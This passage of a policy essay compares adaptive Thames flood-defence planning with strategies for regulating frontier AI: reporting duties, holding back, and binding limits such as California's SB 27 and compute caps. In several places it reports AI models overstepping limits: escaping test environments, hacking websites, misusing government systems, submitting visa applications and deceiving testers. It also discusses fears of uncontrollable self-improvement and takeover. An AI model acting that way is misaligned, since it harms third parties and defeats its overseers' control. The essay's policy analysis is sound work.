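The planners could not know how fast the sea would rise. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports an average rise of about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, relative to the land, but 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards. A barrier built immediately for the worst forecast would have cost billions of pounds and might have proved unnecessary. Instead, the agency asked how high the water could get before each defence stopped being adequate, what would have to replace it, and how long the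 replacement would take. The table shows the current answers, mostly from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Defence | Expected to suffice until | Next step | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | Raise them by about 30 to 60 cm | 10 to 15 years of planning |
| Walls upstream of the barrier | 2050 | Raise some by about 50 cm | Local riverside strategies by 2030 |
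| Existing Thames Barrier | 2070 | Upgrade it, add flood storage or build a new one | Choose by 2040; secure land by 2050 |
| Upstream walls after a second raising | 2120 | Barrier with a second set of gates, and locks for ships | Depends on the option chosen by 2040 |

If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings a deadline forward, but engineers still build the wall to the height already planned. The agency sets each decision date by taking the year a defence is expected to fail and subtracting the time needed to replace it. It expects the existing barrier to be inadequate by 2070, and design and construction take many years, so it has to choose a replacement by 2040.

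Until then the agency is keeping seven options open. This costs money because it needs rights to the land for all of them, and land along the estuary is in great demand. It has marked out areas of interest covering four square kilometres in one stretch of the river and seven in another.

The plan also includes ways to gain time. One is to raise the walls upstream, so that the agency can let higher tides through and close the barrier less often. Engineers then have more time to maintain the gates. The agency limits closures to an average of 50 a year.

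To see whether the plan is still on course, the Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls, barrier closures and the number of people at risk. It checks them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists several dates that changed in the plan's first full update. The deadline for raising the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor moved from 2050 to 2040. The agency also increased the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. The last two changes had more to do with how long it takes to plan, approve and build defences than with the sea.

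The plan may need another correction. РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Financial Times story, cites unnamed officials who say that the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Heavy use has worn it out faster than expected and interfered with repairs. The gates have closed more than 220 times since the 1980s, including 50 times in 2013–14. If a replacement takes the 30 years that the current plan allows, a barrier for 2050 to 2060 would have required a decision between 2020 and 2030. The evidence is second-hand and anonymous, and the Environment Agency's guidance from December 2025 still gives 2070. But if the officials are right, a decision in 2040 would come 10 to 20 years late, even though the plan is well run and the hazard develops slowly.

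### A worked example for AI

A calculation using illustrative rather than measured numbers shows what a strategy of reporting first and imposing limits later would have to achieve.

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that advanced AI poses a serious danger. If it does and no limits are in place, the harm is a loss of 100. Binding limits prevent the harm completely, but they impose a loss of 10 whether or not the danger is real. A reporting duty imposes a loss of 1. If the danger is real, reporting leads to limits in time with probability q, and otherwise the full harm occurs. If the danger is not real, reporting never leads to limits.

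| Choice | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Limits now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reporting first | 101 − 90q | 1 | 21 − 18q | 91 − 90q |

Reporting first has a cost of 1 for the reports, plus a 0.2 chance of a further cost. That further cost is 10 if limits are timely, which has probability q, and 100 if the harm occurs. The expected cost is therefore 1 + 0.2 × [10q + 100(1 − q)], or 21 − 18q.

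On these numbers, reporting first is better than doing nothing if q is above about 0.06, so a reporting duty is an easy choice for a government that would otherwise do nothing. Reporting first is better than immediate limits only if q is above about 0.61, where 21 − 18q falls below 10. Even with a perfect warning system (q = 1), reporting first has a loss of 3, so it improves on immediate limits by at most 7.

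Reporting first has to meet a stricter test under minimax regret. The largest regret from imposing limits is 10, which occurs if there turns out to be no danger. The largest regret from reporting first occurs when the danger is real, and it is below 10 only if q is above 0.9. This calculation makes reporting look better by averaging the cases where the warning works with those where it fails. A planner who used no probabilities would treat the failed warning as a separate case. Reporting first would then have a worst regret of 91, slightly more than doing nothing, because the government would have paid for the reports and still suffered the harm.

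The bar of 0.61 depends heavily on the other numbers. If the probability of danger is 0.1, q has to exceed only 0.11, but if it is 0.5, q has to exceed 0.91. Changing only the harm, to 1,000, raises the bar to 0.96. Changing only the cost of limits, from 10 to 15, lowers it to 0.35. False alarms would raise the bar from 0.61 to 0.72 if they led to needless limits in a quarter of the cases where there was no danger. Two people could therefore agree about how well reporting works and still disagree about whether to wait, because one of them thinks disaster is likelier or limits cost less.

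The value of q depends on three steps. The duty has to catch the sign of danger, officials have to understand what they have been told, and they have to be able to act before the harm occurs. If each step succeeds 85% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, q is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61, which only just meets the threshold for expected cost. For q to reach 0.9, each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

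A chain like this also limits how much a government gains by improving one link. If officials can act in time in only half of all cases, q cannot exceed 0.5, even with perfect reports and perfect analysts. Most of the instruments in the previous section strengthen the first two links. If a law lets officials collect reports but gives them no power to respond, the third link depends on what a legislature can pass quickly.

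The example omits an important option, which is to impose limits now, require reports as well, and lift the limits if the reports are reassuring. If a government could actually lift them, early limits would cost less than 10 and waiting would be harder to justify. If laws tend to stay in force once passed, the full cost of 10 is the right one to use.

### Where the comparison with the sea fails

The Thames plan works partly because the sea rises slowly. At the recent rate of 3.6 millimetres a year, it would rise about 11 centimetres in the 30 years the agency allows for replacing the barrier. The agency can therefore wait until the water is fairly close to the limit before committing to a replacement.

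AI gives planners much less time. At the faster of the UK institute's two estimates, the length of hacking task a model can complete would grow about thirty-four-fold in the two years a new law might take. To start that law in time, a trigger would have to go off when models could handle tasks only about one thirty-fourth as long as the dangerous ones. The danger would then look remote, and legislators would have good reason to suspect a false alarm. Legal triggers are attractive because legislators could wait longer if the law already existed and needed only a decision to activate it.

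The sea is also easy to measure. The record behind the Thames figures goes back to 1911, and anyone can check the trend. Much of the equivalent information about AI belongs to the companies that the rules would restrict. The UK institute's tests show that a government can take some of its own measurements, provided it gets access to the models. But no single measure captures most of the danger from AI the way sea level does for flooding. For example, a model's performance on a long hacking task reveals little about whether it would help someone make a weapon.

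Companies, unlike the sea, can also react to the plan by lobbying against a trigger or changing their products to avoid it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulated firms learn to satisfy the categories in a rule without reducing the harm it was meant to prevent. A developer might split up or relabel a system to stay under a threshold, or pass the risk to its customers. The indicator would then look reassuring while the danger grew elsewhere. Paz argues from complex systems theory and does not show how often AI companies behave this way, but regulators would be unwise to assume they won't. This behaviour would weaken the first link in the worked example.

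Residents respond to flood defences too, although they cannot alter the tide gauge. Between 2009 and the agency's 2021 review, the plan area's population rose by 14% and its number of homes by 17%, so a flood of a given height would now do more damage.

A less discussed difference is that London has an agreed safety standard, under which the barrier protects the city centre against a storm tide with a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Without such a standard, the agency could not say when a wall stops being good enough. No comparable figure exists for the risk that a frontier model may pose, so it isn't clear what a "sell-by date" for an AI rule would mean. The method of Haasnoot and colleagues begins by defining success, which may be the hardest step for AI.

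The Thames planners also had time to wait, because the existing defences were strong and raising the walls would make them last longer. With AI, either waiting or acting may close off a choice for good. If officials wait a year, a company may release an open-weight model that nobody can recall. A year of strict limits may lead a laboratory to close and its researchers to move abroad. Advice to keep options open is of little use when every course of action closes one. Officials then have to rely on their own judgement, rather than the pathways method, to decide which loss would be worse.

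### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

Xavier's framework for public institutions resembles the pathways approach in its use of fixed reviews and conditions agreed in advance. Officials would monitor signs such as how long a model can work on its own, what tools it can use and how reliable it is in a particular field. If specified capabilities or patterns of incidents appeared, stricter access controls, independent reviews or suspensions would begin automatically. Institutions would review their arrangements every three or six months, compared with every five years on the Thames.

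The framework is mainly for ministries, courts and other public bodies, which can suspend their own use of a system far more easily than they can stop a company from building one. Xavier gives no values for the triggers, so officials could adopt the framework and still disagree about whether a trigger had been met.

Paz proposes testing rules in simulations before they take effect. Analysts would model how developers, users and regulators respond to each other, and look for ways a rule might push the harm elsewhere. This resembles robust decision making, with companies' reactions added to the list of uncertainties. Paz presents the simulations as a way to discover unintended consequences rather than to predict what will happen. They would be most useful for finding loopholes in a proposed trigger, since a modeller can ask how a company would avoid it.

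Planners using either approach still have to estimate how long a government takes to respond. Xavier's controls are supposed to start automatically, but someone has to confirm that a trigger has been met, and Xavier does not say how long that would take. The Environment Agency had decades of experience with flood walls, but at its first full review it still had to double or triple the time it allowed for planning some of them.

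## The case for holding back

Some critics reject even the inexpensive measures described so far. They think existing law can deal with harm once it happens, and that even a light early rule is more likely to be expanded than removed.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, favours what he calls "permissionless innovation", which means letting people build and release new technology without asking permission first. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as allowing experiments unless a technology poses a concrete near-term threat, and using narrow laws to handle particular abuses.

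In R Street's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer accepts that there are stronger grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". His cautionary example is nuclear power, which he believes precaution has practically regulated out of existence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counted nuclear power among the successes because engineers kept it fairly safe, whereas Thierer focuses on the electricity that nobody generated. Winter and Bullock concede much of this, and write that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power could have saved. Officials easily overlook losses from unbuilt reactors because they don't appear in any accident record.

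The comparison with nuclear power is a weaker argument against a reporting duty. Regulators held nuclear power back with binding limits, such as licences and construction standards. A company that has to file a report can still release its model. To apply the lesson to California's SB 53, Thierer would need to show that disclosure itself delays useful products, or that it leads to rules that do.

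His test also requires a lot of evidence before the government takes any precaution. A one-in-five chance of disaster is not "highly probable", yet in the worked example above it justified a reporting duty, even if reports led to timely limits in only about 6% of the cases where the danger was real. The test makes more sense for bans, which do much more harm than reporting duties when the fear proves groundless.

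Some legislators think AI already poses a concrete threat. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws cite reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and call these incidents a "warning shot". Thierer could answer that hacking is already illegal, so the right response is to enforce existing laws, but enforcement depends on someone detecting the hacking.

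### Choosing what to measure

A reporting duty isn't neutral, because whoever drafts it has to decide what companies should report, and that choice depends on a theory of where the danger lies. If the theory is wrong, companies assign skilled people to produce the wrong facts, and officials may feel safer than they should. Few legislators writing an incident form in 2025 would have thought to ask whether a model had applied for a visa, but in October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

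Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from supporters of early measures. Winter and Bullock write that governments have been "terrible" at predicting technological progress. They note that the International Energy Agency forecast for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued at roughly 25% a year. Officials studying AI lack the good data and narrow question that the agency had. An early choice of category can also cause trouble. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models, so when a company modifies one, it is often unclear whether the result counts as a new model with its own obligations.

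Legal scholars have made a broader version of the argument. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes continual calls for lawmakers to "future proof" the legal system against new technologies.

The objection is persuasive against detailed forms and fixed thresholds, but less so against a short, general duty to report serious unexpected behaviour, which doesn't require officials to predict what the behaviour will be. Officials can also revise a poor question after reading the first answers, if the law lets them. Even if governments wait, a judge deciding whether a company was careless will need to know what a careful company would have done. Without disclosure, the judge would have to learn this from the parties' lawyers and hired experts.

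### Powers that exist get used

Bullock describes the libertarian fear as giving the government a hammer and hoping that agencies will not start "hallucinating nails". For example, an office set up to read incident reports has to justify its budget, and its staff will notice worrying things because looking for them is their job. Even if they act in good faith, they may ask for stronger powers.

Bullock admits that he can't rule out abuse, but argues that companies as well as the public should benefit in the long run from a government that understands AI. If rapid progress frightens voters into demanding regulation, companies may prefer competent, targeted rules to hasty ones from an ignorant government.

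Both sides can cite events from October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government and other systems, the leaders of President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. They said this was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found no explanation of how the task force would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

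The task force made its demand without waiting for Congress to pass a reporting law, which supports Bullock's prediction that a worried government will act whether or not it has prepared. A statute could at least have defined an incident and set a penalty. But the task force also claimed authority over a whole industry within days of forming, much as Thierer's allies would expect. Bullock explains why companies might accept a capable regulator, but not what would restrain one.

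### Liability, standards and private regulators

Those who favor holding back would still restrain dangerous companies, mostly by having courts and agencies apply existing law after harm occurs, with help from voluntary standards.

Liability has an advantage where officials know little, because it can give companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator has heard of. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. A company that expects to pay for the whole accident saves $10 million on average by running the test, so it has good reason to run it. But if the company has only $100 million to lose, its average saving is $1 million, and it will skip the test. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, the kind SB 53 addresses. It also cannot compensate people if the disaster leaves no working courts.

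Bullock summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil meant to fill this gap. Weil would require insurance, allow punitive damages and impose strict liability for certain harms, which would make a company pay even if it had been careful. These would be substantial new rules, so the proposal doesn't support leaving the law as it is. Insurers would also need information about a company's models to set premiums, which would bring back some of the disclosure that critics hoped to avoid.

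Another idea is private certification. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that the government license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI companies that chose to join. Competition should reward regulators that work quickly and understand the technology. It could also reward those that scrutinize companies too little, so officials would need enough expertise to tell efficient regulators from lax ones. Bullock regards both liability and private regulators as compatible with his strategy.

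Voluntary standards are the easiest option to adopt and to abandon. In August 2026, leading AI companies met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Outsiders can't check whether a company follows a standard they can't read, and developers excluded from the meeting can't follow it. A public voluntary standard would avoid both problems, though companies could still ignore it.

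### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has shown that existing law can reach AI companies. It began investigating them in the summer of 2026, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September. Congress gave the FTC its power over unfair or deceptive business practices long before frontier models existed.

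On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Officials thus gained the power to question a company's managers and read its internal files without a new AI statute. Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

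The FTC's authority is poorly suited to some AI dangers. Curi connects the inquiry to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Consumers had not bought those models, and the owner of a hacked website may never have dealt with the developer. The agency could argue that a company had misled customers about its safeguards, but that would be an indirect way to police a failed experiment. The agency also acted after the incidents had become public.

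This flexibility makes regulation less predictable for companies. SB 53 specifies what a developer must publish and when, whereas a subpoena can arrive at any time, and other companies have to guess which practice prompted it. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic also warned that the government would probably continue to single it out. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify, but did not name them.

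Political control makes the uncertainty worse. A commenter on Bullock's article cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026 that lets the president fire FTC commissioners at will. They call the result "regulation by threat of litigation" and fear that it will discourage small companies, which can't risk losing a large case.

People who oppose AI rules to protect innovation also need to consider the effect of uncertainty about those rules. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (2026) finds mixed evidence that European technology rules have reduced innovation, but more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. A short, stable statute might therefore harm innovation less than broad powers that an agency uses without warning. Defenders of existing law can answer that the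 FTC has so far burdened a few companies that had known incidents, while a statute burdens every company it covers. But that comparison should also include the companies that change their plans because they fear FTC action.

### What disclosure costs

Winter and Bullock used emails as their measure of the reporting burden, which leaves out most of the work. Opponents have not always measured the burden better. In his December 2025 order, Trump called some state AI laws "onerous" without giving a cost for any of them.

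In a hypothetical example, a developer that needed ten extra specialists at $300,000 a year each would spend $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million, and 0.006% for one a hundred times larger. Both shares are small, but the difference suggests why light rules might favour the largest firms. The specialists may be scarcer than the money, and they could otherwise be making the models safer.

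A detailed public account of how a company tests or protects its models may help competitors and thieves. Confidential reporting protects trade secrets better, but it makes the government's files worth stealing. Winter and Bullock would leave such reports to the federal government and want it to start collecting them now, so that its staff gain practice before the reports become more sensitive. That approach is sensible for a well-funded federal office, but it does little to protect the confidential reports that companies already send to a state agency under SB 53.

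In the United States, companies can also object that a disclosure law forces them to speak. In his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by compelling disclosures, but he did not name one. The objection is weak when a law requires plain facts, such as a model's release date, since governments have long required labels on food and medicine. It is stronger when a company must publish its judgement of how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe, because reasonable experts disagree about that. A law that required only test results, without the company's conclusions, would be easier to defend but less informative.

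Rules that differ from state to state add to the cost. Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including over 130 in New York (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that the costs state proposals impose far beyond state borders outweigh the local benefits. They would have Congress govern the national AI market and let states police harmful uses within their borders.

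A count of pending bills exaggerates the conflict among state AI laws, since many bills never pass and most have nothing to do with frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of consensus among the laws on frontier models. If these laws differ only in their reporting deadlines, a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest. Conflicting definitions of an incident would be more expensive, because lawyers would have to assess the same event several times. A single federal standard would solve this, but Congress has not written one.

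### The White House position

Trump's December order is the clearest official statement of the case for holding back. He wanted companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" under a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and he set up a legal task force to challenge state laws that conflicted with this policy. But he also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard, so even here he was objecting more to the states' role and the size of the burden than to disclosure itself.

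The administration's practice became less consistent in 2026. By May some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article that accused the White House of abandoning its light-touch policy. In September Trump signed an accord with AI executives that he called "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first official meeting, but one of the force's leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. This is close to what supporters of early measures want, except that no statute would require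 it.

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. News reports disagree about what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), citing the White House press pool, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also interprets his remarks as a rejection of global rules. Opposing only "globalist" regulation would leave room for American rules such as the October reporting demand, but if he said "robust", companies have less reason to expect him to put that demand into law.

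## The case for binding limits now

Both strategies described so far leave companies free to build more capable models while governments wait for evidence. Supporters of immediate binding limits consider this a gamble, because the conclusive evidence may be an irreversible disaster.

### Irreversible harm

Governments usually learn to control a technology from its accidents, as they did with cars. This works when most people survive each accident and can learn from it. Advocates of limits fear that advanced AI could cause a disaster too large to recover from, especially if a system became able to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of current development is "an existential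 catastrophe for humanity".

That is one engineer's opinion, and the evidence for it is indirect. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Developers can evidently lose control of a model temporarily, but that doesn't mean they will lose control of one permanently.

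People can support limits without being as pessimistic as Scholz. Both sides can appeal to option value, but advocates of limits argue that the possible losses differ greatly in size. They say a country could lose everything if it lost control of a powerful system, while a year of strict limits might mean losing some medical advances and a few laboratories.

Supporters of binding limits also doubt that legislatures can keep up with AI progress. They worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. Progress would then depend less on the number of human researchers, and might be faster than past trends suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

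Legislatures move more slowly. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill introduced in December 2026 and passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Between those dates, the length of hacking task a model can complete would grow six- to sevenfold at the faster of the UK institute's two estimates, even without self-improvement.

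A government that postpones limits is relying on being warned in time. The earlier worked example, in which the warning had to come in time in about 61% of cases, treated that chance as fixed. But rapid AI self-improvement would both increase the danger and shorten the time to respond, so reporting would be least effective when limits were most needed.

### Stating the conditions for precaution

A common complaint about precaution is that it is vague. Almost any activity might cause harm, but so might banning it, and "better safe than sorry" can therefore count against every option. Advocates can answer this by saying when a limit is justified. A workable version would have four conditions:

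- The harm would be very large and impossible to reverse.
- Someone can explain how it would happen, and at least some evidence supports the explanation.
- A clear warning would probably come too late for ordinary legislation.
- The limit covers only the activity that leads to the harm, and officials must loosen it if the evidence becomes reassuring.

These conditions might justify limits on using AI to design more powerful AI. The second condition is the hardest to meet for such limits, because researchers disagree about how far self-improvement could go and whether people would lose control. The conditions would not justify a precautionary ban on image generators, which do serious harm that people can see and courts can address.

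The worked example can make the test more precise. With the same costs as before, immediate limits have a lower expected cost than reporting first when

p > 9 / (100 − 90q)

where p is the probability that the danger is real and q is the chance that reporting leads to limits in time. If q is 0.9, p has to exceed 0.47. If q is 0.5, p has to exceed only about 0.16. These inputs are guesses, but a critic can at least point to the one that seems wrong. Thierer's requirement that a harm be "highly probable" leaves out q altogether.

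### The federal pause bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most sweeping federal limit. According to Cappelletti, their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

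The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first half is too loose for a criminal law, since computers have long exceeded people at some mental tasks and the bill doesn't specify which ones count. The second half describes the feared harm much better, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving that a system had such an ability before the system used it. The temporary pause fits the four conditions better than the permanent ban because it would end once new rules were in place.

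Congress has not passed the bill, which Cappelletti said in September was unlikely to pass. On 8 December, White wrote in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress seemed unable to compromise on AI safety. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it.

Senate negotiators from both parties have discussed a narrower power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

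### California's SB 27 and AB 1

California legislators introduced two more detailed bills on 7 December 2026. SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. Becker said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

These companies would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power among research, reducing risk and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would cap the share of computing power a company could use to build more capable systems. A company would also have to wait before using a new model internally to help train others.

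The Office of Emergency Services, which already receives SB 53's incident reports, would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. It could also require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to reducing risk. Before taking such steps, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. SB 27 would therefore set binding limits with some of the flexibility that supporters of reversible measures want. If the office relaxed the caps after reassuring reports, the drawbacks of early limits would be smaller than the worked example assumes. But the required findings may slow the office both when it tightens limits and when it relaxes them.

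AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), state-assigned evaluators would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) adds that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

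AB 1 would mostly impose process duties, although it would also let the state issue emergency orders. SB 27 goes much further, because a company could report everything accurately and still have to slow down.

Neither bill is law, and legislators will not begin work on them in earnest until 4 January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on Governor Newsom's November recommendations, which include a power to cap self-improvement, but that promise does not commit him to signing SB 27, and he could still veto it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 11, a separate bill introduced the same day, would impose an outright moratorium. It appears to be the temporary halt on self-improving AI described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

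Mowshowitz supports both AB 1 and SB 27, but writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he would have been too worried that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Self-improvement may now be so close, he writes, that "I no longer think we can afford to not take that risk". He also no longer expects a federal law to deal with the problem. He does not claim that officials have become more competent. His change of mind is reasonable if his forecast is roughly right. If self-improvement is many years away, his earlier worry about a badly run law would again be a good reason for delay.

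### What one company's restraint achieves

Companies could slow down without a law, and Anthropic has done so to some extent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

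The estimate comes from a model of an uncertain process, and its makers favour slowing AI down. Still, a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. A pause can be worthwhile for other reasons, such as better protection against theft, but it gives governments very little extra time.

Advocates infer that a limit has to bind every leading company. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of SB 27, said companies were neglecting basic safety practices because they feared falling behind. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of these companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

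Larsen and Dean (2026), two other forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimate what a shared cap might achieve in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing it uses to advance capabilities from about two-thirds to about a fifth, and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. That is far longer than the estimated effect of Anthropic's pause, although the two estimates measure different events. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy. California's bills could not take effect by January 2027, when the cap in their estimate starts.

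### Objections to limits

A cap written too early may restrict the wrong thing. Under a 15% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 15,000 for research, but it could raise that to 30,000 by buying another 100,000 chips. Better algorithms would also let it achieve more with the same chips. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it uses fractional caps like this one. Quarterly adjustments could fix some of these problems if an office that mostly handles emergencies can hire people who understand AI research.

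Companies might also move their research elsewhere. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) examined a proposed California ballot measure that would create a commission able to delay some increases in AI capability. It concluded that companies might change their research or investment decisions, but that this was uncertain. Many opponents of limits worry more about China. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since the American models they learn from would be less capable and there would be fewer advanced methods to steal. This is a good answer to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, but Chinese companies could still narrow the gap through their own research. The argument also supports a federal limit better than a state one, because a company that moved from California to Texas could carry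 on as before.

Caps are also hard to enforce. An inspector would have to decide whether a project makes a model safer or more capable, when many projects do both. A company could hide forbidden research on unmonitored chips. On the website for their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic audit is too weak to verify a slowdown that companies have reasons to evade. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%.

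Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on AI research first need independently checked reports of how companies use their computing power. Even a rule that only delays the internal use of a new model would need them. Supporters of early, reversible measures could readily back these reports but would disagree about what comes next, since Lifland wants companies to begin slowing down as soon as possible.

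### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement between early reporting, holding back and immediate limits comes down to five questions:

- Does the information arrive? Supporters of early measures expect reports and tests to reveal dangers that companies would otherwise keep private. Those who would hold back expect officials to ask for the wrong facts, while advocates of limits fear that the most important warnings will come too late.
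- Whom do the rules favour? Critics think that compliance costs protect the largest developers. Defenders reply that the strictest duties apply only to those developers, so smaller competitors should gain.
- Do limits follow? Supporters of early measures want reports to lead to stronger rules if the evidence justifies them. Opponents of regulation fear that stronger rules will come regardless, and advocates of limits fear that legislators will treat a reporting law as a substitute.
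- Can a government act in time? Reporting first depends on a fast response to a warning. Advocates of limits doubt that legislatures can manage one, and opponents fear what a government might do with powers that let it move faster.
- Do the measures last? A reversible measure has to survive long enough to be useful and still be easy to remove if it fails. Opponents expect even bad rules to stay in force, while advocates of limits worry that a later government will drop good ones.

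## What incident reporting has caught and missed

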